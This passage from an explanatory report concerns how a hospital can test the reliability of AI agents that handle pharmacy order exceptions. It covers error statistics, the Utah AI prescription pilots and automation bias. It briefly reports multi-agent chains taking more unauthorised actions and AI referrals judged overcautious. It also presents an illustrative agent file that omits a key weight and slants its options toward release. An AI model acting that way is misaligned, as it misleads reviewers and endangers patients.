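The enoxaparin order took six steps, which would give 94%. At 95% per step, the 20-step case would succeed only 36% of the time.

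In practice, steps affect one another, and an agent may notice and repair an earlier error. For example, the fresh weight from the ward would have allowed the agent to correct a calculation that used the wrong weight. If the agent repairs half of its errors, its effective success rate per step is 99.5%, and it completes 90% of the 20-step cases.

Errors can also carry forward. Suppose that at the tenth step the agent writes itself a note of the two weights but omits that one was the patient's own guess. The note contains nothing false, but every later step that depends on it is more likely to go wrong. If the success rate falls to 95% for each of the remaining ten steps, the chance of finishing correctly is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.95¹⁰, or about 54%. Testing each step with clean inputs would miss this. Microsoft had a related problem in 2023, when its Bing chatbot became erratic in long conversations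 and the company limited their length.

Multiplying error rates can also mislead when a second agent checks the first. If an agent errs on 10% of orders and an independent checker misses 10% of those errors, 1% of orders still contain an error. But Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. In the worst case, the checker misses every error and the rate stays at 10%. Pan and colleagues also report that in some chains of command, passing work through more agents led to more unauthorised actions, even when the agents completed more tasks. The hospital therefore has to test whole cases with the checker included, because it can't calculate the overall error rate from separate tests of each agent.

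### Reliability as the length of task an agent can finish

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a given probability. Task length is measured by the time a skilled person would need. METR gives horizons for 50% and 80% success, and the 80% horizon is always shorter.

In a simple model, the horizon shrinks quickly as the required success rate rises. If the chance of failure is the same in every minute of work, the 80% horizon is ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of one hour would then have an 80% horizon of 19 minutes and a 99% horizon of 52 seconds. METR fits a curve to results on tasks of different lengths instead of assuming a constant failure rate, so its ratios can differ from these.

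METR measures its horizons mostly on software tasks, and an hour of programming is not comparable to an hour spent on a disputed dose. A horizon is also hard to estimate for a model that completes nearly every task, because there are few failures to show the task length at which its success rate drops. And a horizon averages over tasks, so agents A and B could have the same 80% horizon. It helps a hospital judge how long a case it might give an agent, but it can't replace repeated runs of the same case.

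### Will more capable models be reliable anyway?

Two imperfect models with equal accuracy can behave as differently as agents A and B, so accuracy alone does not measure reliability. One objection is that reliability will follow from capability, since an agent that is always right is also always consistent and can truthfully report full confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds for a perfect agent, but reply that models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder ones.

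High average success limits how inconsistent an agent's outcomes can be. If average success is a, outcome consistency cannot be lower than (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.96 at 99% success, 0.81 at 95% and 0.36 at 80%. An agent may reach 99% on tablet substitutions, and its outcomes would then be almost fully consistent. For difficult exceptions at 80%, consistency could be anywhere between 0.36 and 1, and only repeated runs can measure it. High accuracy on a clean test also does not guarantee that an agent will perform as well when messages are reworded or a field in the record changes.

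There is little public evidence on newer models. Princeton's results stop at May 2026 and don't include Claude Opus 4.8. The data company Toloka compared GPT-5.6 with GPT-5.5 on its own private tasks and reports in *GPT-5.6 got smarter. Then it kept acting* that the newer model did worse under matching settings, both on average and in repeated runs. Toloka tested the two models at different times and can't rule out hidden changes by the supplier. One vendor's test doesn't show that reliability is falling, but it supports the rule of retesting after any change of model.

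### Which measures matter for which work

Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more freely an agent acts, the more reliable it has to be. They write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but is unacceptable if it works alone.

When an agent handles exceptions, its mistakes are actions, so the hospital should give most weight to pass^k for each class of order and to the number of serious rule violations. If the agent uses its own confidence to decide which orders to pass on, discrimination is the next most important measure. If the discrimination score is near 0.5, the hospital needs fixed rules for passing on orders, such as sending every anticoagulant order to a pharmacist. Robustness to rewording also matters a great deal, because ward staff write in their own words.

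Agents that prepare decisions need different tests from agents that act. τ-bench counts a run as successful if the database ends up in the right state, which works for an agent that changes orders. An agent that writes a file for a pharmacist changes nothing in the record, so the hospital has to score the contents of the file. Calibration matters more for these agents, because a pharmacist will give more weight to a recommendation marked "90% certain" than to one marked "60% certain". It also matters more that the agent looks up the same information each time it handles the same case, although looking it up in a different order is usually harmless.

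The hospital could run the agent on the enoxaparin case ten times and count how many files mention both weights and where each came from. If all ten recommend 68 mg but only seven mention that the patient guessed the other weight, the agent has perfect outcome consistency, but three files don't give the pharmacist the fact that best explains the recommendation.

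## How many observed cases does a claim of reliability need?

Suppose the agent writes ten files on the enoxaparin case and all ten mention that the patient guessed one of the weights. An agent that leaves this out of one file in four on average would still produce ten complete files in a row about 6% of the time, so the hospital can't confidently rule out an omission rate that high. A stricter claim needs more cases, and dangerous cases are usually scarce.

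### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the agent's true failure rate, the share of cases in which it does something the hospital has defined in advance as a failure. If one case has no effect on another, the chance that n cases in a row go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so for large n the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean cases the limit is about 1 in 100, and after 3,000 it is about 1 in 1,000. The agent's true failure rate may be much lower than the limit. The 95% means only that an agent with a failure rate above the limit would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean run.

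Each failure makes the claim more expensive.

| Failures seen | 95% upper limit | Cases needed for a limit of 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | about 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | about 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | about 6,300 |

The hospital has to choose the number of cases before it starts. If it plans 3,000 cases, sees one failure and then continues to 4,700, it gives a bad agent a second chance to pass. An agent that fails once in 1,000 cases on average has a 5% chance of passing at 3,000, but a 7.7% chance of passing at one of the two points. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, describes this problem, called optional stopping, and recommends methods whose guarantees hold whenever the tester stops, though they usually need more cases.

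### Fifteen days or two years

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean cases needed | At 200 orders a day | At 4 high-risk orders a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 1.5 days | 75 days |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 15 days | 750 days |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 150 days | 20 years |

The pharmacy could therefore support a claim of 1 in 1,000 for its stopped orders as a whole in just over two weeks. But only about 60 of those 3,000 orders would be high-risk, and 60 clean cases support a claim of only about 1 in 20. If an agent got one high-risk order in 20 wrong and made no other mistakes, a patient could receive a dangerous dose every five days. The agent's overall failure rate would still be 1 in 1,000, because high-risk orders are 2% of the total.

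Three months of testing would cover 360 high-risk orders. If none of them were wrong, the upper limit on the error rate would be about 1 in 120, which still allows one wrong high-risk order a month.

Testing alone can therefore support quite strict claims for routine substitutions. For the high-risk orders, it can support a claim of about 1 in 100 in a reasonable time, and a much stricter claim needs other support, such as a limit on what the agent can do. For example, an ordinary program could recalculate every enoxaparin dose from the protocol and block any that was too high. The program would have few inputs, so its developers could check it across the whole range of weights and kidney results. It couldn't detect that a weight was a guess, so the hospital would need another rule that accepts only measured weights.

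The hospital could also pool evidence with others. Ten similar hospitals would together have 40 high-risk orders a day and reach 3,000 in 75 days. They would all have to run the same configuration, though, and an agent that works on one hospital's records may fail on another's.

### Four assumptions behind the number

The first is that the test cases match the pharmacy's operational profile. Two weeks in August contain few of the orders that a winter flu outbreak brings. Pan and colleagues recommend concentrating some tests on conditions where failures are likely or severe. That finds faults faster, but the share of failures in such a test isn't the failure rate in service. The hospital can estimate that rate only by testing each class of case separately and weighting the results by how often it occurs in service.

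The second assumption is independence. If a supplier runs out of one tablet, the agent may make the same substitution 40 times in a day, and 40 successes then reveal little more than one. Survey statisticians use a rough correction for this. If cases come in groups of m similar ones and the correlation of results within a group is r, then n cases are worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

independent ones. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the pharmacy's 3,000 cases are worth about 545, and the limit rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 180.

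Field data on self-driving cars show that this matters in practice. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 disengagements, in which a test car left autonomous mode, reported by four companies in California between December 2017 and November 2019. If the events were independent, the variance of the monthly counts around the expected number should be about equal to that number. The variance fitted this pattern for Cruise and Zoox, but it was twice the expected number for Waymo and three times for Pony AI. Waymo's disengagements per mile seemed to be falling slightly, but when the researchers allowed for the extra variation, they couldn't distinguish the trend from no change. The pharmacy can't make this check on a clean run because it has no failures to compare, so it has to count how many different situations its cases contain.

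Statistical analyses of such data usually assume exchangeability, which means that the order of the cases does not affect the analysis. Xie doubts that this assumption holds for language models in service. In real use, people adapt their requests to earlier answers, the documents a model searches change, and the results of one tool call influence the next.

The third assumption is that the grading is correct, and strict claims are very sensitive to it. If the pharmacists who grade the agent's work overlook 40% of its errors, the limit after 3,000 apparently clean cases is 1 in 600. Graders also reject right answers. If they do so once in 100 cases, a perfect agent will appear to fail 30 times in 3,000. A second pharmacist should review every reported failure and a random sample of the successes, because reviewing only the failures can only improve the agent's score.

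The last assumption is that the system stays the same for the 750 days the pharmacy needs to collect 3,000 high-risk cases. If the agent is built on an outside supplier's model, the supplier may well replace that model sooner.

### What a change does to the evidence

A new model or a new line in the prompt can change the agent's behaviour on any case, because the agent uses its model and prompt every time. In principle, either change resets the count of observed cases to zero. A change to one tool may have a narrower effect. If the hospital replaces the program that checks stock, it can keep its evidence on orders that never needed a stock check, provided it can identify those orders from the logs and the new tool hasn't changed how the agent chooses between its tools.

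The hospital can sometimes save more by comparing the two versions. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two behave differently, so

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of difference

Suppose the old version had 3,000 clean cases, and the hospital then runs both versions on 30,000 other orders and finds the same action every time. The old version's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, and the two versions differ on fewer than 1 in 10,000 orders, so the new version's failure rate is below 1.1 in 1,000. Confidence in this limit is 90% instead of 95%, because either of the two limits it combines could be wrong. Nobody has to grade the 30,000 orders, since the hospital only checks whether the actions match. An agent varies from run to run, though, so some actions will differ and pharmacists will have to grade those.

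High-risk orders are again the difficulty. The pharmacy sees 1,460 of them a year, and would need 20 years of records to find 30,000.

Sometimes the change is outside the agent. Xie writes that when monitoring detects that a system has entered a new regime, its operators may have to suspend the old guarantees and rebuild them. This would apply if, for example, the hospital opened a children's ward and the agent began to receive orders with doses it had never handled.

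### The classical limits

Engineers met the same problem in aircraft software, where the usual target is no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one computer and 340 years for a thousand. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA concluded that no statistical method could avoid the need for so much testing. They considered having several versions of a program vote. This helps enough only if the versions fail independently, and showing independence at such low failure rates would take as much testing as supporting the original claim.

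Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They showed that someone who starts with no opinion about a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for some time without failing, should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. By this reasoning, after two years and 3,000 clean high-risk orders, the pharmacy should still put the chance of at least one failure in the next 3,000 at about 50%. They also examined other evidence, such as mathematical proof and the record of similar products, and found none strong enough to close the gap between the reliability that testing can show and the reliability that aircraft need.

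The pharmacy's target of 1 in 1,000 orders is much less strict, and testers can observe enough common cases to check it. For rare cases, the pharmacy faces a smaller version of the aircraft engineers' problem, so it has a reason to count other evidence as well.

### Combining earlier evidence with a clean run

Bayesian inference starts with a degree of belief and updates it as results come in. It usually requires a complete prior distribution, which states how likely every possible failure rate is before the test, and few people can provide one honestly. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues set out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), requires the assessor to state only one or two beliefs. The calculation then uses the prior distribution consistent with those beliefs that gives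 the least favourable result.

Suppose the pharmacy's assessor has examined the dose-checking program and the agent's design, and is 70% confident that the failure rate on high-risk orders is at most 1 in 10,000. The hospital wants to claim a rate of at most 1 in 1,000. In the least favourable case, the 70% all sits at exactly 1 in 10,000 and the remaining 30% sits just above 1 in 1,000, where a clean run counts least against it. After n clean orders, the confidence in the claim is at least

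0.7 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.7 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.3 × 0.999ⁿ)

This comes to 85% after 1,000 clean orders and 95% after about 2,330. The table shows how the requirement depends on the starting belief.

| Prior confidence in 1 in 10,000 | Clean orders needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 1,000 | At 4 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 3,270 | 820 days |
| 70% | about 2,330 | 580 days |
| 90% | about 830 | 210 days |

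With a prior confidence of 50%, the hospital needs more cases than the plain zero-failure bound requires. But the Bayesian result is a degree of belief about the failure rate, while the plain bound describes how often a bad agent would pass.

The obvious criticism is that the length of the test, seven months or more than two years, depends on a number somebody has judged rather than measured. A supplier eager to sell will find reasons for 90%. The belief also has to rest on evidence other than the clean run, or the hospital counts the same evidence twice. And it has to be a belief in a lower failure rate than the one claimed. An assessor who is 70% confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000, and has no view on anything lower, is still only 70% confident after any number of clean cases, because in the least favourable prior all the doubt lies just above 1 in 1,000, and the run can't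 distinguish a rate just above 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 1,000 itself.

Other critics find the method too pessimistic, since nobody believes a failure rate can take only two values. The assumption that tests are independent may be a more serious weakness. Kizito Salako and Xingyu Zhao argued in 2023 that it can make Bayesian assessments extremely optimistic, and they extended the conservative method to include doubts about it.

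It is hard to see what would justify 90% confidence in a rate of 1 in 10,000 for a language model before any live use. That confidence is easier to defend for the agent combined with a dose check that has only a few inputs, at least for errors the check can catch.

### From old records to live patients

A hospital can gather its cases in four ways, and it makes sense to start with those that can't hurt anybody.

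Historical replay gives the agent old orders and compares its answers with what the pharmacists did. It needs few resources, and a year of records holds about 73,000 stopped orders, 1,460 of them high-risk. But replay can't show what replies the agent's questions would have received. In the enoxaparin case, the agent asked the ward for an up-to-date weight. If the pharmacist who handled the old order never asked, the record contains no reply, and the testers have to stop there or make one up. Old orders also reflect last year's medicines and protocols.

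In a simulation, a second language model or a pharmacist with a script plays the ward and supplies the missing replies. The hospital can stage situations it hopes never to see, such as a ward reporting the wrong patient's weight, and can make the record system time out. But the testers choose how often each situation occurs, so a simulation can't establish how often the agent will fail in service. A simulated nurse may also be clearer and more patient than a real one during a night shift.

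In shadow mode, the agent works on live orders but its output has no effect. The pharmacists decide as before, without seeing the agent's answers, so the hospital can compare each answer with an independent decision. The cases arrive in their real mix, with whatever is wrong with the hospital's data that day. If the agent needs to ask something and messages the ward, its output does have an effect, because nurses spend time answering and may change the order themselves. If it doesn't message the ward, the hospital has the same problem as with replay. Shadow mode also can't show how pharmacists behave once they have the agent's file in front of them. And it takes as long as live use. At four high-risk orders a day, 3,000 shadow cases take 750 days.

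Only limited live use can fill these gaps. The hospital might start with tablet substitutions on two wards, with a pharmacist approving each one, and add further classes as the results come in. It should record what the agent proposed before the pharmacist changed anything. Otherwise the results measure the agent and the pharmacist together, and are weak evidence of how reliable the agent will be once the pharmacist stops checking.

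### Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used an AI system to renew prescriptions for patients in Utah. The patient proves their identity and photographs the medicine's label. The system compares the label with a national record of dispensed prescriptions, asks about side effects, allergies and other medicines, and then recommends a renewal or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a treatment, change a dose or handle controlled drugs.

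The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of physician review for prescription renewals. For the first 250 patients, physicians review every renewal decision before the prescription goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after it goes to the pharmacy. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. The parties signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "Draft" in its title.

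Press reports describe the phases differently from the agreement. Fortune (2026) puts the first phase at 250 renewals per category of medicine, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company checks only 10% of cases in the second. The agreement is the better authority, and Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* matches its figures for the first two phases.

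A second company, Nolla Health, began a similar trial in Utah in October 2026 with eight acne creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients in advance and for the next 400 afterwards. Assuming one decision per patient and no failures, the zero-failure bound gives the most that these numbers could prove.

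| | Patients in first phase | Limit if all clean | Patients in first two phases | Limit if all clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 | 1 in 84 | 1,250 | 1 in 420 |
| Nolla | 100 | 1 in 34 | 500 | 1 in 170 |

The smaller numbers may be reasonable for acne creams, where the most likely harm is red or peeling skin. Doctronic's list of 192 entries is more varied and includes five drugs that prevent blood clots. If patients asked for every medicine equally often, only six or seven of the first 250 renewals would be for one of those five, and six or seven cases without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of one in three. Fortune described a count of 250 renewals in each category, which would have been a much stronger design.

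Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the reviewer wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician reviewed these cases, and at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of all recommended renewals. Physicians considered 31% of the system's referrals overcautious. The state's data sheet, quoted in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

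According to an early status report on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic rated its disagreements with physicians as carrying no, minor or minor-to-moderate risk.

The 97% deserves less weight than the 91%, because the second physician saw only the objections and could only raise the figure. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered, so they could agree with the AI and be wrong if that information was incomplete. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what a dispensing record may lack, including recent kidney results and a newly diagnosed illness that the patient doesn't mention.

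The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides prepared for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is encouraging about the AI, but the reviewers disagreed with each other in roughly one case in eleven. With that much disagreement, no number of cases will support a claimed error rate of 1 in 1,000. The state has started an independent evaluation, and FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* reports that the state is also setting up a network of outside evaluators for later trials.

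The operational profile is uncertain too. The state acknowledges in its memorandum that nobody can yet characterise the safety of such renewals with confidence, partly because nobody knows how patients who choose the service differ from those who don't. Doctronic had advertised 99.2% agreement with clinicians, but according to its proposal to the state, that figure refers to treatment plans in 500 urgent-care consultations, not to prescription renewals. Repeat use also makes the cases less independent. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine.

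For the most dangerous drugs, the state relied on restrictions instead of larger samples. Its memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms, from the list. For three of the clot-preventing drugs, it proposed asking about bleeding before every renewal, limiting the first supply to 30 days, and adding a physician visit with a kidney check at about day 90.

The state made progress depend on results as well as the number of cases. The Utah Department of Commerce told the medical board in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that Doctronic must demonstrate consistent safety in the first phase before the second can begin. The agreement's description of the phases names the measures, such as the rate of agreement with physicians, but gives no pass marks. In October 2026, a physician still had to approve every renewal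 that the system recommended, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

The system may change in the meantime. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune it to approve more renewals where physicians found it overcautious, and the proposal attached to the agreement includes feeding clinical outcomes back into the AI's training. Results from patients reviewed before such a change are evidence about the earlier version. The agreement's three phases count patients from the first one onwards, and it has no rule for restarting the count after an update.

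## Does human review make an agent that only prepares decisions safe?

Utah's reviewing physicians judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered. A pharmacist who decides from the agent's file is in the same position. Review therefore protects patients only when the pharmacist notices that a file is wrong or incomplete.

### How a file can settle the decision

Suppose the agent in the enoxaparin case had used the first weight in the record and never asked the ward for a new one. Its file might then look like this.

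1. Recommendation: release the order as written, 80 mg twice a day.
2. Reason for the stop: a discrepancy in the recorded weight, resolved from the admission record.
3. Check: at 80 kg the protocol gives 80 mg per dose. Kidney clearance is 34 ml a minute, above the limit of 30.
4. Options: (a) release now, or (b) hold the order while the ward weighs the patient, which delays treatment of a clot in the lung.
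5. Sources: admission record, laboratory result, hospital protocol.

The calculations in this file are correct and its sources exist, but a pharmacist who signs it gives 160 mg a day to a man who should get 68 mg.

The main problem is that the file omits the nurse's measurement and the lower clearance that goes with it. Everything on the page is consistent, so reading it more carefully wouldn't reveal the omission.

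The options are also slanted, because the agent states the risk of holding the order, which is delayed treatment, but not the risk of releasing it, which is bleeding. Because the recommendation comes first, the pharmacist reads the rest as support for it. After reading "release", the pharmacist sees a clearance of 34 as a test the order has passed. Without the recommendation, they might notice how close 34 is to 30 and ask how reliable the weight was.

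The admission record would have exposed the mistake, since it shows that the patient gave the weight himself. The pharmacist could open it in a minute, but nothing in the file gives them a reason to.

### How many errors remain after review

If the agent errs in 5% of files and the pharmacist catches 60% of the errors, the share of wrong decisions is

5% × (1 − 0.6) = 2%

Reviewers also reject good advice. If the pharmacist wrongly changes 1% of the correct recommendations, the error rate rises by 0.95 percentage points, to nearly 3% of decisions.

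The pharmacist's 60% catch rate depends on the type of error and the time available for each file. Suppose half of the agent's errors are visible on the page, such as a miscalculated dose, and half are omissions. With six minutes per file, the pharmacist catches 80% of the visible errors and, by opening the record, 40% of the omissions. With two minutes, there is no time to open the record, and the rates fall to 70% and 10%. The table applies these invented rates to 200 files a day and leaves out cases where the pharmacist wrongly rejects good advice. The catch rates for rare and plausible errors are also assumptions.

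| Situation | Agent's errors | Caught | Left | Wrong orders a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six minutes per file | 5% | 60% | 2.0% | 4 |
| Two minutes per file | 5% | 40% | 3.0% | 6 |
| Nine errors in ten are omissions, six minutes | 5% | 44% | 2.8% | 5.6 |
| Nine errors in ten are omissions, two minutes | 5% | 16% | 4.2% | 8.4 |
| Errors look plausible and have a source | 5% | 35% | 3.3% | 6.5 |
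| Errors are rare and attention drops | 0.5% | 30% | 0.35% | 0.7 |

An agent that makes a tenth as many errors is still much safer, but the benefit is less than tenfold if the pharmacist stops expecting mistakes. There is good evidence that people are more likely to miss things that are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searching pictures of bags for tools missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

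With four high-risk orders a day and the same 5% error rate, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors misses one every twelve or thirteen days. A hurried reviewer, when most of the errors are omissions, misses one every six days, which is hardly better than one every five days with no review.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. A randomised trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested for it in 44 physicians in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers gave half the physicians access to error-free recommendations and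 the other half access to recommendations with deliberate errors in three cases.

Physicians offered error-free AI advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those offered flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so the gap on those three was probably about twice as large. Reading the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted it. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

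*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring a catch rate. In the study, 46 physicians working in dermatology were each given 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw an AI assistant's answer with its citations, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their own wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

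In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician had started with the right answer and the assistant was wrong. The physician kept the right answer in 31 of them, or 65%. Physicians who saw no supporting source kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%), while those who thought a source supported the assistant did so in only 8 of 23 (35%). These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the supporting sources at random, so the questions with a misleading source may have been harder. The pattern still matters for the enoxaparin file, where the linked protocol would fully support the calculation even though the weight would be wrong.

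*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the experiment with the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review reports that, when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%, among very experienced ones.

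People can also give an AI's advice too little weight. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays did no better on average with help from an AI that was more accurate than most of them, because they underweighted its output. If a hospital only warns its pharmacists about automation bias, they may reject more good advice without catching more errors.

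Physicians don't always copy what they are given. In the trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, patients used a chatbot before seeing a specialist. A classifier could hardly distinguish the physicians' notes for these patients from their notes for patients who hadn't used it. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but the notes could also be similar because the chatbot made little difference to the decisions.

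### Comparing the pair with each alone

A person with an agent can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the agent alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments conducted between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, the combination scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower than the better of its two members (Hedges' g = −0.23). According to MIT Sloan (2024), where the research took place, the combinations often fell short in decision tasks and showed more promise in creative ones. They were also more likely to succeed where people were already better than the AI.

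The experiments predate current models, but later trials with physicians fit the pattern. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 50 physicians to work with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians working without it.

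Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study allows the same comparison. Its published counts imply that the assistant was right in 644 of the 736 decisions.

| | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Physicians alone | 70.8% |
| Physicians with the assistant | 82.6% |
| Assistant alone | 87.5% |
| Physician or assistant right | 94.0% |

The physicians would have scored higher by accepting every answer, and higher still if they had always known whom to believe. This is a weak argument for removing the pharmacist, because an exam question contains all the facts needed to answer it, whereas a pharmacist may know something about the ward that isn't in the record. But it does show that, besides being competent, a reviewer has to tell the agent's good answers from its bad ones.

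### The evidence from Nairobi

The best-known field study found that AI support reduced errors. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi, where most patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship. In early 2025, about half of its officers worked with AI Consult, a tool built on GPT-4o that checks what the clinician enters in the patient's record. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow mark means a review is advised. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who must acknowledge it but can leave the decision unchanged.

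*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had a tool called AI Consult and others did not. Independent physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main study period, they found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with AI Consult, or about one treatment error avoided for every 14 visits.

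These are errors in the notes, and the tool also encouraged clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in documentation. The raters agreed only modestly on what counted as an error. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they were not feeling better. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients had no follow-up data. OpenAI, which makes the underlying model, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

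The benefit also took effort. During the first month, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only about 4%, which could be due to chance. Penda then coached its staff and showed each clinician how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell from 35–40% to 20%. Visits in the AI group took a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 in the non-AI group.

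*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports less encouraging results from a later randomised trial of the same tool. The researchers analysed 9,347 patients of 103 clinical officers. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days (such as an unplanned return with the same symptoms, a missed diagnosis or a death), occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

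The tool again improved the notes and treatment plans. In these clinics, ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than accepting bad advice. Expert reviewers judged 92% of 1,000 red alerts at least mostly safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 19.5% of them and ignored 23.2%. The reviewers considered the clinician's response justified in 28.4% of cases.

Neither study is much help in estimating how often a hospital's pharmacist will catch the agent's errors, because the roles are reversed. At Penda, the AI checked a plan that the clinician had entered after examining the patient, whereas in the pharmacy a person checks facts that the agent has gathered. If AI Consult misses something, the clinician still has the patient in the room, but a pharmacist may have no other information to rely on if the agent leaves out the patient's weight. The Nairobi results therefore better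 support having the agent check the pharmacist's decisions than having the pharmacist check the agent's files.

### Remedies and their evidence

Having pharmacists decide before they see the agent's recommendation does not eliminate automation bias, but it keeps them in practice and records what they thought before seeing the advice, so the agent's influence can be measured. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that compared AI as a first opinion with AI as a second opinion. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, and neither clearly outperformed the AI alone. The physicians in the dermatology study also answered first, and they still gave up a third of their right answers when the assistant was wrong.

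The first judgment has to rest on the original record, or the agent's omissions will affect it too. At six minutes an order, this takes 24 minutes a day for the four high-risk orders, which most hospitals could manage. For all 200 orders it takes 20 hours, and the agent saves little work. The pharmacist should also see the agent's view before calling the doctor, because Penda found that clinicians struggled to act on advice that arrived after they had explained the plan to the patient.

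Links to sources help reviewers catch some errors. In the dermatology study, the assistant was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supporting citation and 65.8% of the others, so a missing or irrelevant source is a useful warning. But a source that seems to support a wrong answer makes reviewers easier to mislead, and a link can't reveal a fact the agent left out. Explanations can also fail to protect reviewers. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

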